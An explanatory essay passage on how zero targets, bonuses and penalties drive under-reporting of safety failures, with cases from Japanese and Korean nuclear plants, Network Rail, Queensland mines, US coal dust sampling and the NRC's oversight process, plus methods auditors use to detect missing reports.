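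Other cases support the explanation. The 13 cases without misconduct include cracked bolts that TEPCO found at three reactors. It replaced them all, which is much easier than replacing a shroud, and told the government about the work. Other companies under the same rules had also left cracks unreported. According to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, Chubu Electric had left eight cracks at one reactor out of its reports, and Tohoku Electric had not reported cracks it found in pipes in 1988. According to the government's report, the other companies' records contained no falsifications, so they seem to have omitted findings rather than invented entries.

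However, the crack rules don't explain all of TEPCO's falsification. In 1991 and 1992, TEPCO falsified leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor. The tests checked the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and allowed some leakage, up to a numerical limit. Even with this allowance and with inspectors present, TEPCO manipulated the result to make the leak rate look low. It also hid a loose bolt, a problem unrelated to cracks, from an inspector.

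The government blamed TEPCO for leaving decisions to a small group and for ineffective audits. TEPCO said that nobody in its nuclear departments could express an opinion. The rules on cracks gave staff a reason to hide defects, and weak supervision let them do so for years.

The regulator judged that the cracks posed no immediate risk, but concealing them still harmed safety because TEPCO did not review in detail the cracks it found in several of the shrouds it replaced. Those shrouds could have provided evidence about how fast such cracks grow.

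### What Japan changed

In October 2003 Japan introduced fitness-for-service assessments, which decide whether a cracked part can stay in use. The company must examine cracks with ultrasound, estimate how fast they will grow and calculate whether the part will remain strong enough. The detailed methods and limits come from the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers. The company must keep the results and report them to the regulator.

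As a simplified example, suppose a crack is 8 millimetres deep, grows by 2 millimetres a year and would not endanger the part until it reached 20 millimetres. The part has about six years left. If an inspection a year later finds that the crack is 12 millimetres deep, it has grown twice as fast as expected and the part has only about two years left. Under the new procedure, the company can use the change in depth to decide when to act, whereas under zero tolerance it would have recorded both measurements only as failures.

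Under the procedure, a company that wants to avoid a repair could underestimate a crack's depth or growth instead of hiding the crack. The limit could also be too lenient. Nuke Info Tokyo, a newsletter by opponents of nuclear power, headlined its article on the proposal "Defect Standards". But recording a crack lets others measure it again and check its growth, which they can't do if the company hides it.

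Alongside the new crack limits, Japan made the companies' own inspections a legal duty, at intervals of no more than 13 months, and created an organisation to review them, which chooses some items at random without warning. It also clarified which events companies must report, improved the protection of whistleblowers and raised the maximum fine for a company to 100 times that for an individual. The companies set up a public online library of faults, including minor ones. Because these reforms came in together, any later improvement in reporting would not show how much the crack limits had contributed.

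### The power failure at Kori 1

At Kori 1, South Korea's oldest reactor, managers hid a safety event even though no rule about cracks was involved. On 9 February 2012, the reactor was shut down for maintenance and was drawing power through only one of its three grid connections. A worker's mistake during a test cut that connection. One emergency diesel generator was out of service and another failed to start, so the plant had no power to cool the reactor core or the used fuel.

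Staff restored power within 12 minutes. By then, the reactor's cooling water had warmed from 36.9 to 58.3 °C, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1*. The fuel was undamaged and no radioactivity escaped.

The law required the plant to report such a power loss immediately, however quickly staff dealt with it. Instead, the plant's manager decided not to report it and deleted the records. The regulator's official at the plant knew nothing about it for over a month. Nakano reports in *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* that the event came to light because a local politician heard about it in a restaurant and began asking questions.

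The regulator found that pressure to keep a perfectly clean operating record contributed to the manager's decision. Kori 1 had recently become the first South Korean reactor to receive a licence extension. Lee (2013), in *A Revisit to the Recent Human Error Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, adds that the extension, granted in 2008, had made it the country's best-known ageing reactor, and that public concern about power failures was high after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

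None of these accounts describes a formal target or bonus for trouble-free operation, so Kori 1 is not a documented case of gaming an official zero target. The pressure the regulator described came from the plant's reputation. Nakano notes that the manager was about to move to the company's head office, which might have given him a personal reason to avoid a scandal, but the regulator is not reported to have cited this as a motive.

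Managers could still feel they must have a perfect record after their company abolishes its zero target. What the company says after the first reported failure may matter more than the target it sets.

The concealment also delayed repairs to the plant's defences. Kim and Kang's *Kori 1 SBO and Maintenance Rule in Korea* attributes the event partly to poor control over which equipment was out of service at the same time. An honest report would have exposed this problem at once. Instead, staff moved nuclear fuel the next day although the emergency generator was still not working, according to prosecutors' findings in Eco-Business' *IAEA to conduct inspection of Gori-1 blackout*.

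### When a zero target does least damage

A zero target is safest for tasks that people can control. Burnham contrasts asking a worker never to be injured with asking them to wear protective equipment on every visit to the shop floor. Both demand perfection, but the worker can decide to wear the equipment. A comparable target for a refinery would be zero overdue tests of pressure-relief valves.

A zero target also works better when a reported zero can be checked against another record. At BP's Cherry Point refinery, auditors could compare the reported count of zero overdue inspections with the inspection dates. An unrecorded sprain, by contrast, may leave no evidence except the worker's memory.

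The table applies these two tests to some possible targets.

| Proposed target | Can staff control the result? | What could expose a false zero? | Is zero a sensible yearly target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overdue valve tests | Largely | Test certificates and dates | Yes, with spot checks |
| No deaths | Partly | Death certificates and police records | Yes, but most sites will meet it by luck |
| No recordable injuries | Partly | Clinic notes, if the worker went to a clinic | Only if the company can detect hidden injuries |
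| No cracks in old steel | Only partly | Another inspection of the same part | No, a limit on size and growth is better |

Even a suitable zero target needs a way to handle exceptions. If a valve cannot be tested without shutting down the plant, an engineer should be able to postpone the test by recording a reason and a new date. The company would then count approved postponements separately, and an auditor could see whether they were increasing. Without this option, staff who cannot do the test on time may be tempted to sign it off anyway.

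A company should also keep the full counts and the details of less serious events, even if it announces only whether it reached zero. In *Vision zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and colleagues (2020) developed leading indicators to accompany the long-term aim of zero. Companies can answer these indicators with a yes or no, a five-point score or a frequency. A score or frequency preserves differences that a yes or no would hide. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that companies could also use the indicators to judge performance. That would create new reasons to exaggerate the answers.

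Zero tolerance makes more sense for concealment than for accidents. South Korea was right to require a report of every power loss like the one at Kori 1, even if staff restore power within minutes. But if managers expect the same punishment for reporting a failure as for hiding it, they have a reason to hide it, because they might not be caught.

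## Attaching rewards and penalties, and checking that reports are complete

People have more reason to manipulate a number when money or jobs depend on it. Suppose a site manager will get a £20,000 bonus if the site records fewer than five injuries this year. It has recorded four when a worker cuts her hand on an unguarded machine and needs stitches. A guard would have cost £50,000, but leaving the injury out of the log costs nothing unless someone finds out.

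If the manager has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose £100,000 in pay, the expected cost of hiding the injury is £5,000, far less than the bonus. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, the expected cost is £30,000, which is more than the bonus. A company can therefore reduce the temptation by paying a smaller bonus or checking the log more thoroughly. The calculation leaves out honesty, which stops many people from falsifying a record, and pride, which can tempt people to falsify one even without a bonus.

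### An experiment with word puzzles

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether goals lead people to overstate their results. They had 154 students make words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. They told one group to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

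The students then checked their words with dictionaries and marked on an answer sheet whether they had made at least nine words in each round. They put the sheet and their workbook into separate sealed boxes, and the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of cash. Without the students' knowledge, a final puzzle had different letters for each of them, so the researchers could match every answer sheet to its workbook.

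| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | Overstated when they had eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal of nine words, no payment | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 each time | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Students with a goal overstated their results more often than students without one. The difference between paid and unpaid goals was small enough that it could be due to chance, so a company that drops a bonus but keeps the target may not remove the temptation to overstate results.

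Students were most likely to claim success when they had missed the goal by one word. Some may have made an honest mistake, such as not noticing that one of their nine words was invalid. But carelessness should also have led students to understate their results, and in the groups with goals, overstatement was more common.

Most students were honest, even with cash in front of them and apparently anonymous. Only one took money without also claiming to have earned it, which suggests that people find it easier to exaggerate a claim than to steal openly. An injury rule that leaves some cases in doubt gives people a similar opportunity to misreport. The experiment used a word puzzle, with no injured worker and no supervisor applying pressure, so it cannot show how much under-reporting a target causes at a real site.

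### How many injuries go unreported

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies and found that 20 to 91 per cent of injured or ill US workers did not report the problem to their managers or claim workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages.

The estimates range from 20 to 91 per cent because the studies counted different things. The 91 per cent figure is the share of nursing home workers with recent low back pain who had not claimed compensation, and many of them may not have needed to. The 20 per cent figure is the share of apprentice carpenters who had ever failed to report an injury to their managers. A Michigan survey gives stronger evidence of under-reporting because it covered workers who had missed more than a week of work with a diagnosed strain disorder, and 25 per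 cent of them had not claimed compensation.

The workers' reasons for not reporting injuries included fear, paperwork, not knowing how to report, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. Removing a bonus might make workers less afraid to report, but it would not reduce the paperwork.

A company can also leave out injuries it knows about. In 2008 the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues published a study of 38 contractors on one large US construction site. A single insurance programme covered them all, so the researchers could compare medical claims with the contractors' official injury logs. For every 100 workers, the contractors had logged about three injuries a year and left out about 11 that met the recording rule.

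The researchers also surveyed workers about each company's safety climate, meaning how seriously it seemed to take safety. According to the summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* (Park and Yoon, 2021), companies with a poor climate had left out 81 per cent of eligible injuries and companies with a good one 47 per cent. If two such companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53, so a client who chose the contractor with fewer logged injuries would pick the one with the poorer safety climate.

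### Prizes, punishment and US rules

Many employers offer workers a prize for a month or a year without injuries. According to Park and Yoon, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that rewards for low injury rates and fear of discipline commonly discourage reporting. In a GAO survey published in 2009, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had felt pressure to give workers too little treatment in order to hide or play down an injury.

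The evidence against punishment is stronger than the evidence against prizes. In 2012 the GAO estimated that about a quarter of US manufacturers had safety incentive schemes, but it found little research on their effects, none of it conclusive. According to Kyung and colleagues, workers in the study of apprentice carpenters reported fewer injuries where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, but more where employers rewarded them for having no injuries. This suggests that prizes discourage reporting less than discipline does, but it doesn't show that prizes encourage reporting, because companies that offer them may also have better reporting systems.

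US law makes a similar distinction. A 2016 rule from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, forbids employers to punish workers for reporting an injury. In a 2018 memorandum, OSHA explained that employers may still reward low injury rates, and may even withhold a prize after someone reports an injury, if they take adequate precautions to ensure workers feel free to report. For example, they could also reward workers for pointing out hazards, or train them in their right to report. OSHA warned that merely telling workers to report may not be enough when the prize is large.

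This still leaves pressure from colleagues. If one sprained ankle costs each member of a 20-person team a $100 prize, the injured worker has a reason not to report it, even without any pressure from managers.

### Network Rail's missing injuries

Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used certificates, league tables and contracts to reward low injury counts. British law then required employers to report serious, or "major", injuries and "lost-time" injuries, which kept someone from their full normal duties for more than three days.

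Network Rail and its contractors reported about three lost-time injuries for every major one in 2005/06, but only about one for every major one by 2009/10. Directors believed the fall in lost-time injuries was real. They had bought better gloves and banned Stanley knives for some tasks, which could have prevented minor injuries without preventing serious ones. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation questioned the figures, and after pressure from the trade union Unite, Network Rail's chairman commissioned a review from the industry's safety body.

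RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that Network Rail's maintenance and projects divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in five years. They had recorded 854, so about 40 per cent of the estimated total was missing. RSSB based its estimate on an assumed ratio of 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major injury.

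The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It would fall by about half with the two-to-one ratio that construction companies reported, although they probably under-report too. RSSB had better evidence from Network Rail, which reminded its staff and contractors in mid-2010 what the law required. Over the next six four-week reporting periods, they classified 82 of 801 minor injuries as reportable, compared with 32 of 835 in the same periods a year earlier. The ratio of lost-time to major injuries rose to 2.7.

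The total number of recorded minor injuries had hardly changed, so some of the missing cases had probably been recorded as less serious. But when Network Rail searched five years of records, it found only 76 more lost-time injuries. Many entries lacked the necessary detail, and too much time had passed to ask the people involved.

Network Rail's league table ranked its 40 maintenance units on safety. A unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but could earn them back by writing a good report on the accident. However, units also earned points for long periods without a reportable injury. In 2009/10, a team that went a year without one earned ten points for each of its members. A unit with the average staff of 430 could therefore miss out on 4,300 points because of one reportable injury.

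Managers of the ten lowest-ranked units had to explain their ranking to the maintenance director. When Network Rail recalculated the table without the injury measures, no unit moved more than nine places, because safety tours by managers had contributed far more points than the injury measures. Front-line staff still thought that injuries mattered most, and such a false belief about a scoring system can discourage reporting as much as the system itself can.

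Staff also faced more personal pressures. Teams won branded fleeces and mugs for a year without a reportable injury, and notice boards listed each section manager's injury-free days. After a reportable injury, the section manager had to travel to London to see the maintenance director. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety, but the managers expected a reprimand. Some workers told RSSB that colleagues who reported injuries had lost overtime or been given worse shifts.

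About 80 per cent of the missing injuries were in the projects division, where contractors did most of the work. Many contractors believed they would lose contracts if their injury rate was high, especially after Network Rail suspended one of them, Carillion, from bidding in 2006. Some had an unwritten policy of not reporting. Others kept an injury below the three-day limit by paying the worker to return on light duties. This worked only because nobody checked whether the worker could do the normal job. RSSB also found that people had moved working hours from one project to another to lower the second project's injury rate.

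Contractors relied heavily on workers with no guaranteed hours. After an accident, a company might test everyone nearby for drugs and alcohol. These workers could go unpaid for up to ten days while they waited for the results, so one person's report could cost a whole team its wages.

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, although some managers had misunderstood the rule on light duties. It did not interview a representative sample, so its findings show which pressures existed but not how common each one was.

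SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) describes how Unite had criticised Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses that depended partly on safety. In its press release, Network Rail (2011) took comfort from a "clear conclusion" that there was no link between the under-reporting and executive bonuses. RSSB, however, found an indirect link between injury rates and bonuses, though it did not believe this had been a significant cause of the under-reporting. The committee that set the directors' bonuses for 2009/10 had noted a 30 per cent fall in the injury rate, a figure that was inaccurate. Unlike Transocean after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, it also cut the bonuses by a fifth, mainly because three workers had died.

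Nobody at Network Rail had routinely compared its injury databases, and its directors did not monitor the ratio of lost-time to major injuries. The regulator had mentioned the falling ratio in papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 but had not asked the company to act.

RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring injury rates but stop using them as targets, remove them from bonuses and personal objectives, and audit its data. Network Rail had already taken injuries and injury-free days out of its league table. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk* then extended the checks to subcontractors and labour suppliers, and auditors visited six contractors for Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013).

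Reporting remained a concern. RailStaff (2012) quotes Network Rail's safety director as saying that the company received only 1,200 near-miss reports in 2011, while Shell received about 35,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in size and in the work they do.

### Deaths in Queensland's mines

After six workers died in Queensland's mines and quarries between July 2018 and July 2019, the state government commissioned a review of every death there since 2000. *Review of all fatal accidents in Queensland mines and quarries* (Brady, 2019) examined 47 deaths and advised the industry to stop relying on its lost-time injury rate.

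One objection was that companies can manipulate the rate, because it depends on how they manage injuries after they happen. International Coal News describes an older report that linked under-reporting in Queensland to awards for mines with no lost-time injuries.

Brady also objected that a mine can honestly report no lost-time injuries and still have the kinds of problems that lead to deaths. Many of the conditions that led to the deaths had not injured anyone before. In ten cases people knew about a fault but had not acted on it, and nine deaths followed known near misses. In 17 cases the worker had no training for the specific task.

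Brady recommended that the regulator instead track serious accidents, which are injuries that require admission to hospital. A doctor decides whether to admit a patient, so the mine has less control over the count. The regulator could also use reports from hospitals to look for accidents that the mines had not reported. In 2020 the mines minister told the Queensland Parliament that the regulator had adopted the serious accident rate.

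This measure has weaknesses too. Admission can depend on how far away the hospital is and how many beds it has, as well as on the injury. Serious accidents are also rarer than lost-time injuries, so the rate at a single mine will vary more by chance.

The regulator also accepted Brady's proposal to treat reports of "high potential incidents", meaning events that could have caused serious harm, as a measure of how willing mines are to report. A rise in these reports would then be welcome, but it could also mean that dangerous events are becoming more frequent, so the regulator has to consider it alongside the serious accident rate.

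Brady's claim that deaths follow a cycle of rising and falling vigilance is less convincing, because chance may be enough to explain the pattern. Deaths averaged about 2.4 a year. At that rate, by the Poisson formula, chance alone would produce a year with no deaths about once in 11 years and a year with six or more about once in 28.

### Comparing the log with medical records

An auditor who suspects that injuries are missing can compare the injury log with clinic visits or compensation claims, as Probst and colleagues did. The auditor doesn't need to check every case. If a site has left out one in five recordable injuries, ten recordable cases drawn at random from the clinic's files have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing from the log.

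Park and Yoon studied a South Korean electronics company that had received no reports of work-related muscle or joint disorders since 2016. In a 2017 survey, 55 per cent of the 2,862 employees who replied had felt such symptoms in the past year, and 653 people thought that work was at least half the cause. Only 12 per cent of those invited replied, and people in pain may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else at the company had symptoms, 653 is far more than the zero cases reported. In 2016 the company's clinic was already looking after 445 employees with severe, recurring pain.

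Symptoms don't prove that a worker had a reportable disorder, since under Korean rules a compensation claim required at least four days of medical care. The survey therefore shows that the count of zero deserved investigation, but it doesn't show how many cases were missing. Medical records omit workers who treat themselves or tell a doctor that they were hurt at home, and compensation claims omit anyone who was afraid to file one.

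### Estimating what two lists both miss

An auditor can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of injuries to estimate how many injuries are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose a site's log has 60 injuries, its clinic has records of 50, and 30 are on both lists. The log therefore includes 60% of the clinic's injuries. If it also includes 60% of all injuries at the site, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are on neither.

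The log contains 30 of the clinic's 50 cases, or 60 per cent. If it is equally complete for all other injuries, its 60 entries are 60 per cent of the true total, which must be 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = injuries on list A × injuries on list B ÷ injuries on both

In the example, this gives an estimated total of 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 injuries. The two lists together contain 80 different injuries (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are on neither.

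Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, applied the method to injuries in 2013. The official register listed 70,063 injuries and an insurance company listed 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, so about 16,000 injuries, or 16 per cent, were on neither list. The paper's text gives this last number as 13,522, but its percentages for separate groups of workers fit 16,000 better.

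The estimated share on neither list was 23 per cent for workers with insecure, poorly paid jobs and 15 per cent for those with secure ones. It was much lower for serious injuries, at 3 per cent when the worker was admitted to hospital, compared with 18 per cent when the worker did not visit a hospital or specialist. The low share for hospital admissions supports Brady's preference for counting them.

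The method assumes that being on one list does not make an injury more likely to be on the other. But someone who reports an injury to an employer may also be more likely to claim insurance. If so, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small. In the example, suppose a supervisor had also driven 40 injured workers straight home and persuaded them to tell nobody. Neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 140.

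Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a clerk misspells a name and the auditor fails to recognise that a case appears in both sets of records, the overlap shrinks. Kreshpaj and colleagues had an identification number for each worker, and treated reports dated within a week of each other as the same injury.

### Suspicious ratios and clusters

The ratio of minor to serious injuries, which exposed the problem at Network Rail, is easy to check. A sprained wrist is easier to hide than a broken leg, so underreporting tends to lower the ratio. But the ratio doesn't change if a site hides the same share of both, and it can also fall because better gloves have prevented minor injuries.

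The check is unreliable when there are few injuries. A small contractor that normally has nine lost-time injuries a year has about a 12 per cent chance of having five or fewer in a given year, without hiding any. The normal ratio also varies with the work, and RSSB warned against treating three to one as a fixed standard. If regulators treated it as one, a manager could satisfy them by hiding a few major injuries as well.

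When the limit is above zero, an auditor can look for results that bunch just inside it. Suppose the limit is ten leaks a year, and many similar sites report these totals:

| Leaks reported | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 15 | 14 | 24 | 3 | 11 | 10 |

Judging by the totals on either side, about 13 sites should have had ten leaks and about 12 should have had eleven, so roughly ten sites seem to have moved from eleven to ten. The word puzzle experiment gives a reason to expect this, because students were most tempted when they had just missed the goal.

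The cluster does not prove that anyone lied. A site with ten leaks by November may have taken extra care in December, as the limit is meant to encourage. The cluster also does not show which of the 24 sites to suspect. An auditor could check whether those sites recorded an unusual number of December leaks as just too small to count. Looking for a cluster also cannot expose a site that had 30 leaks and reported two, because two is far below the limit.

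### Coal dust and unannounced samples

Breathing coal dust can cause black lung, an incurable disease. From the early 1970s until 2016, US law generally limited the dust in a coal mine's air to 2 milligrams per cubic metre, and mine operators took many of the air samples themselves. A miner carried a pump that drew air through a filter during the shift. The operator posted the filter to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which weighed the dust.

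An operator could cheat by hanging the pump in clean air or by removing dust from the filter. In 1989 MSHA staff noticed that some filters had a white spot in the middle of the grey dust, and suspected that someone had blown air back through them. In 1991 Peabody Coal, one of the largest US producers, pleaded guilty to tampering with samples and paid a $500,000 fine. That April the government accused about 500 companies of tampering with samples from more than 800 mines.

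Most of those companies contested the accusations, arguing that accidents, such as someone stepping on the pump's hose, could also push air backwards and leave a white spot. A judge ruled that the spots did not prove deliberate tampering, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 1998. The spots had given investigators good reason to look further, but investigators could not use them to tell which companies had cheated.

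In 1998 the Louisville Courier-Journal, a Kentucky newspaper, reported that many operators' samples contained so little dust that experts doubted they came from a working coal face. Miners told its reporters how they had faked samples. Because the suspicious results were close to zero, a search for bunching just below the legal limit would have missed them.

Inspectors can avoid these tricks by arriving unannounced and taking their own samples. In 1996 a federal advisory committee recommended that the government take over the sampling it used to enforce the dust limit. But surprise visits are expensive, and many inspectorates make few of them. Of the 1,015 inspections Queensland's mines inspectorate carried out in 2019–20, 215 were unannounced, according to International Coal News.

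A few visits can easily miss a problem. If a mine exceeds the dust limit on one day in five, a single visit has an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and five visits on random days still have a 33 per cent chance.

Mine staff may also have time to prepare for an inspection. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, guards at the gate radioed a warning when inspectors arrived. By the time inspectors reach the coal face, a crew can improve the ventilation or slow the cutting machine. An auditor can look for this by comparing the mine's coal production during inspections with its production on ordinary shifts.

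## Reviewing indicators once nearly every plant passes

A regulator learns little from even complete and honest reports if nearly every plant passes. The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process has been close to that point for years, and in 2026 the agency used the good results as a reason to inspect less.

### How results determine inspections

The NRC introduced the process in 2000 to replace assessments that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. NRC inspectors carry out a standard set of baseline inspections at every plant. The NRC gives each problem they find a colour, from Green for very low risk to Red for high risk. It then uses these findings and the plant's indicators to place the plant in one of five columns.

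A plant with only Green results is in Column 1 and gets only the baseline inspections. One or two White results usually put it in Column 2, where inspectors also check whether the plant has found and fixed the cause. Column 3 is for degraded performance. Plants in Column 4 get the heaviest oversight of any still allowed to operate, and plants in Column 5 may not run.

A fourth scram within 7,000 hours can therefore bring extra inspectors to a plant even if the baseline inspections found nothing wrong. If the limit is too loose, the scrams don't trigger those extra inspections.

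### The test on 17 reactors

Before the process began, the NRC tested the indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already rated: three as superior, four as average, four as declining and six as poor performers on a watch list. The indicators generally separated the superior reactors from the poor ones but were less effective for average performance. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' ratings best.

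Some reactors had poor ratings because of problems, in their design or elsewhere, that no indicator covered. The NRC expected its inspectors to keep finding such problems.

The managers already knew which reactors were best and worst, so an indicator that separates them adds little. An indicator would be more useful if it showed which average plant was about to decline. The test also used the managers' opinions as the correct answers, although the NRC wanted the new system to depend less on opinion.

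### Davis-Besse

One of the four average reactors was Davis-Besse in Ohio. In early 2002 all its indicators were Green. That March, workers discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's head, a thick steel lid that helps contain radioactive material. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and corroded the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

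None of the indicators measured corrosion. The closest was coolant leakage, which stays Green up to half the legal limit, and this leak was far too small to reach that. A tighter limit might have prompted questions, but how dangerous a small leak is depends on where it is, so someone still had to inspect the vessel head.

The NRC's inspections had missed the corrosion too, and the agency changed its oversight afterwards. Four years later, GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) found that the oversight process was still weak at recognising early signs of decline. Inspectors told GAO that decline often came from complacent managers, human error or a failure to correct known problems. Apart from performance in emergency drills, the indicators did not measure any of these directly.

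Davis-Besse shows that a plant can be Green throughout and still be in serious danger. It does not show how often this happens.

### How rarely indicators leave Green

Between 2001 and 2005, plants submitted more than 30,000 indicator results, of which 156, or about 0.5 per cent, were outside Green. Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings, of which 98 were outside Green.

These percentages understate how active the process was. The 156 results amount to about three for every two reactors over the five years. Together with the 98 findings, they led the NRC to increase its oversight of 79 of the 103 reactors at some point. Five of those reached the highest level of oversight that still allowed a reactor to operate.

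King (2026) reported to the NRC's commissioners, in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, that the average number of non-Green indicators per year was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. If the earlier average was about 30, as in GAO's figures, the later average was about four.

Every non-Green indicator in the later period involved a sudden disturbance to the plant, such as a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown). By that account, the indicators for coolant leakage, emergency drills and workers' radiation exposure stayed Green at every US plant for ten years.

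### Safer plants or easier limits

Plants may have become safer, or operators may have learned to stay inside limits that hardly changed. Both could be true.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that significantly raise the chance of core damage. The yearly number fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. The NRC runs the programme that identifies them, and its criteria have stayed fairly constant, so a plant cannot lower the count by interpreting an indicator's definition generously. Since 2020 there have been about half as many scrams a year as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. A scram is also hard to hide, because the plant stops producing electricity.

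Inspection findings are harder to interpret, because the number that inspectors make depends partly on how they work. King separates Green findings made by inspectors from those that became obvious when equipment failed or the plant's operation was affected. Findings that became obvious in this way fell by 25 to 50 per cent over 20 years. Those made by inspectors fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, after the NRC had trained inspectors to apply its criteria more consistently, and rose again after the pandemic.

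The number of non-Green findings has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015. Some of the fall came from changes to the security thresholds, and King attributes much of the rest to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. This is a real gain in safety, but it does not mean that equipment fails less often.

Scrams fell by half and non-Green indicators by 86 per cent. A fixed limit can produce that gap without any gaming. Suppose every reactor averaged one scram per 7,000 hours in the early years and now averages half that. By the Poisson formula, the chance of more than three scrams in 7,000 hours falls from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, a drop of about nine-tenths. Real reactors differ from each other and the other indicators measure different things, but genuine improvement could explain most of the 86 per cent fall.

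King's figures include only results that crossed a limit, so they cannot be used to tell whether plants cluster just inside one. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, describes a recent query about the Hatch plant in Georgia, where the reactor's power dropped and settled just short of the 20 per cent change that counts. Operators then kept it between about 78 and 82 per cent, allowing for the effects of xenon, a gas that builds up in the fuel and slows the reaction. The industry argued that this later drift should not count. Benney gives no sign that the operators were protecting the indicator, and they were following established procedures. But whether the event counted depended on a difference of about two percentage points, which is weak evidence of how well the plant was run.

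Overall, the evidence suggests that plants really have improved. As a result, a typical plant can now get much worse before it reaches the old limits, so those limits detect little. The good results could justify either tighter limits or fewer inspections, and the NRC chose fewer inspections.

### The revision that the NRC dropped

The NRC had considered revising the indicators before. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* page described a "holistic review" of all of them that would run through 2020. The staff began another review in 2025, after the 2024 ADVANCE Act required the agency to make its oversight more efficient.

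*Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025* (Geary, 2025) lists options for the staff, who might change thresholds, drop indicators or create new ones from data that companies already collect. Some indicators might stop moving plants between columns and instead help inspectors decide where to spend their time.

Industry representatives wanted any new indicator to save more inspection time than its data collection would take. They warned that even existing data would need more checking before companies could submit it to the NRC. They later added that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use without new indicators.

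The staff soon decided a wholesale revision would not bring the benefits they had expected. They turned to the inspections and left the indicators for case-by-case review from January 2026. Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, called this "a missed opportunity" in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He had hoped for indicators that would also suit new reactor designs.

The original plan was to improve the indicators first and then cut inspections in the areas they covered well. The NRC instead cut the inspections without improving the indicators.

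### The decisions of January and March 2026

In January the commissioners changed how results move a plant between columns. Three White findings in one broad area, such as reactor safety, used to put a plant in Column 3. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that several White results will no longer add up in this way.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell voted against the change. No plant had collected enough White findings to reach Column 3 since 2015, which Crowell took as a sign that the rule might be working. The rule may be unnecessary, or it may be why plants fix their second White finding so quickly. It is unclear from the record which is true, but keeping a rule that no plant triggers takes little effort.

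The commissioners also decided that a White finding no longer counts towards a plant's column if the plant identified the problem itself, although inspectors still follow it up. Crowell supported this change. Unlike a zero target, it gives plants a reason to look for their own faults and report them. It also gives them a reason to want credit for the discovery. By May the industry body NEI had published a paper by Riti proposing changes to how the NRC classifies findings that plants identify themselves.

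The commissioners made the larger decision on 25 March, approving the staff's plan to cut baseline inspections by 38 per cent. The table shows the yearly hours for a typical two-reactor site.

| Type of inspection | Hours before | Hours in the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
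| Indicator checks, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Engineering inspections had taken an average of 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners' decision memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), changed this to one every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. That change alone would bring the total cut to 44 per cent, but the commissioners also kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to end, which adds some hours back. The NRC still gave the total cut as 38 per cent in its public summary.

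Inspectors also no longer use a separate procedure to verify indicators. They now check the indicators as part of other work, and check those for emergency preparedness every two years. King's reasons for the change were that the procedure had produced very few findings, mostly about data handling, and that very few of them changed an indicator's colour. Inspectors also said the procedure took more time than its safety value justified.

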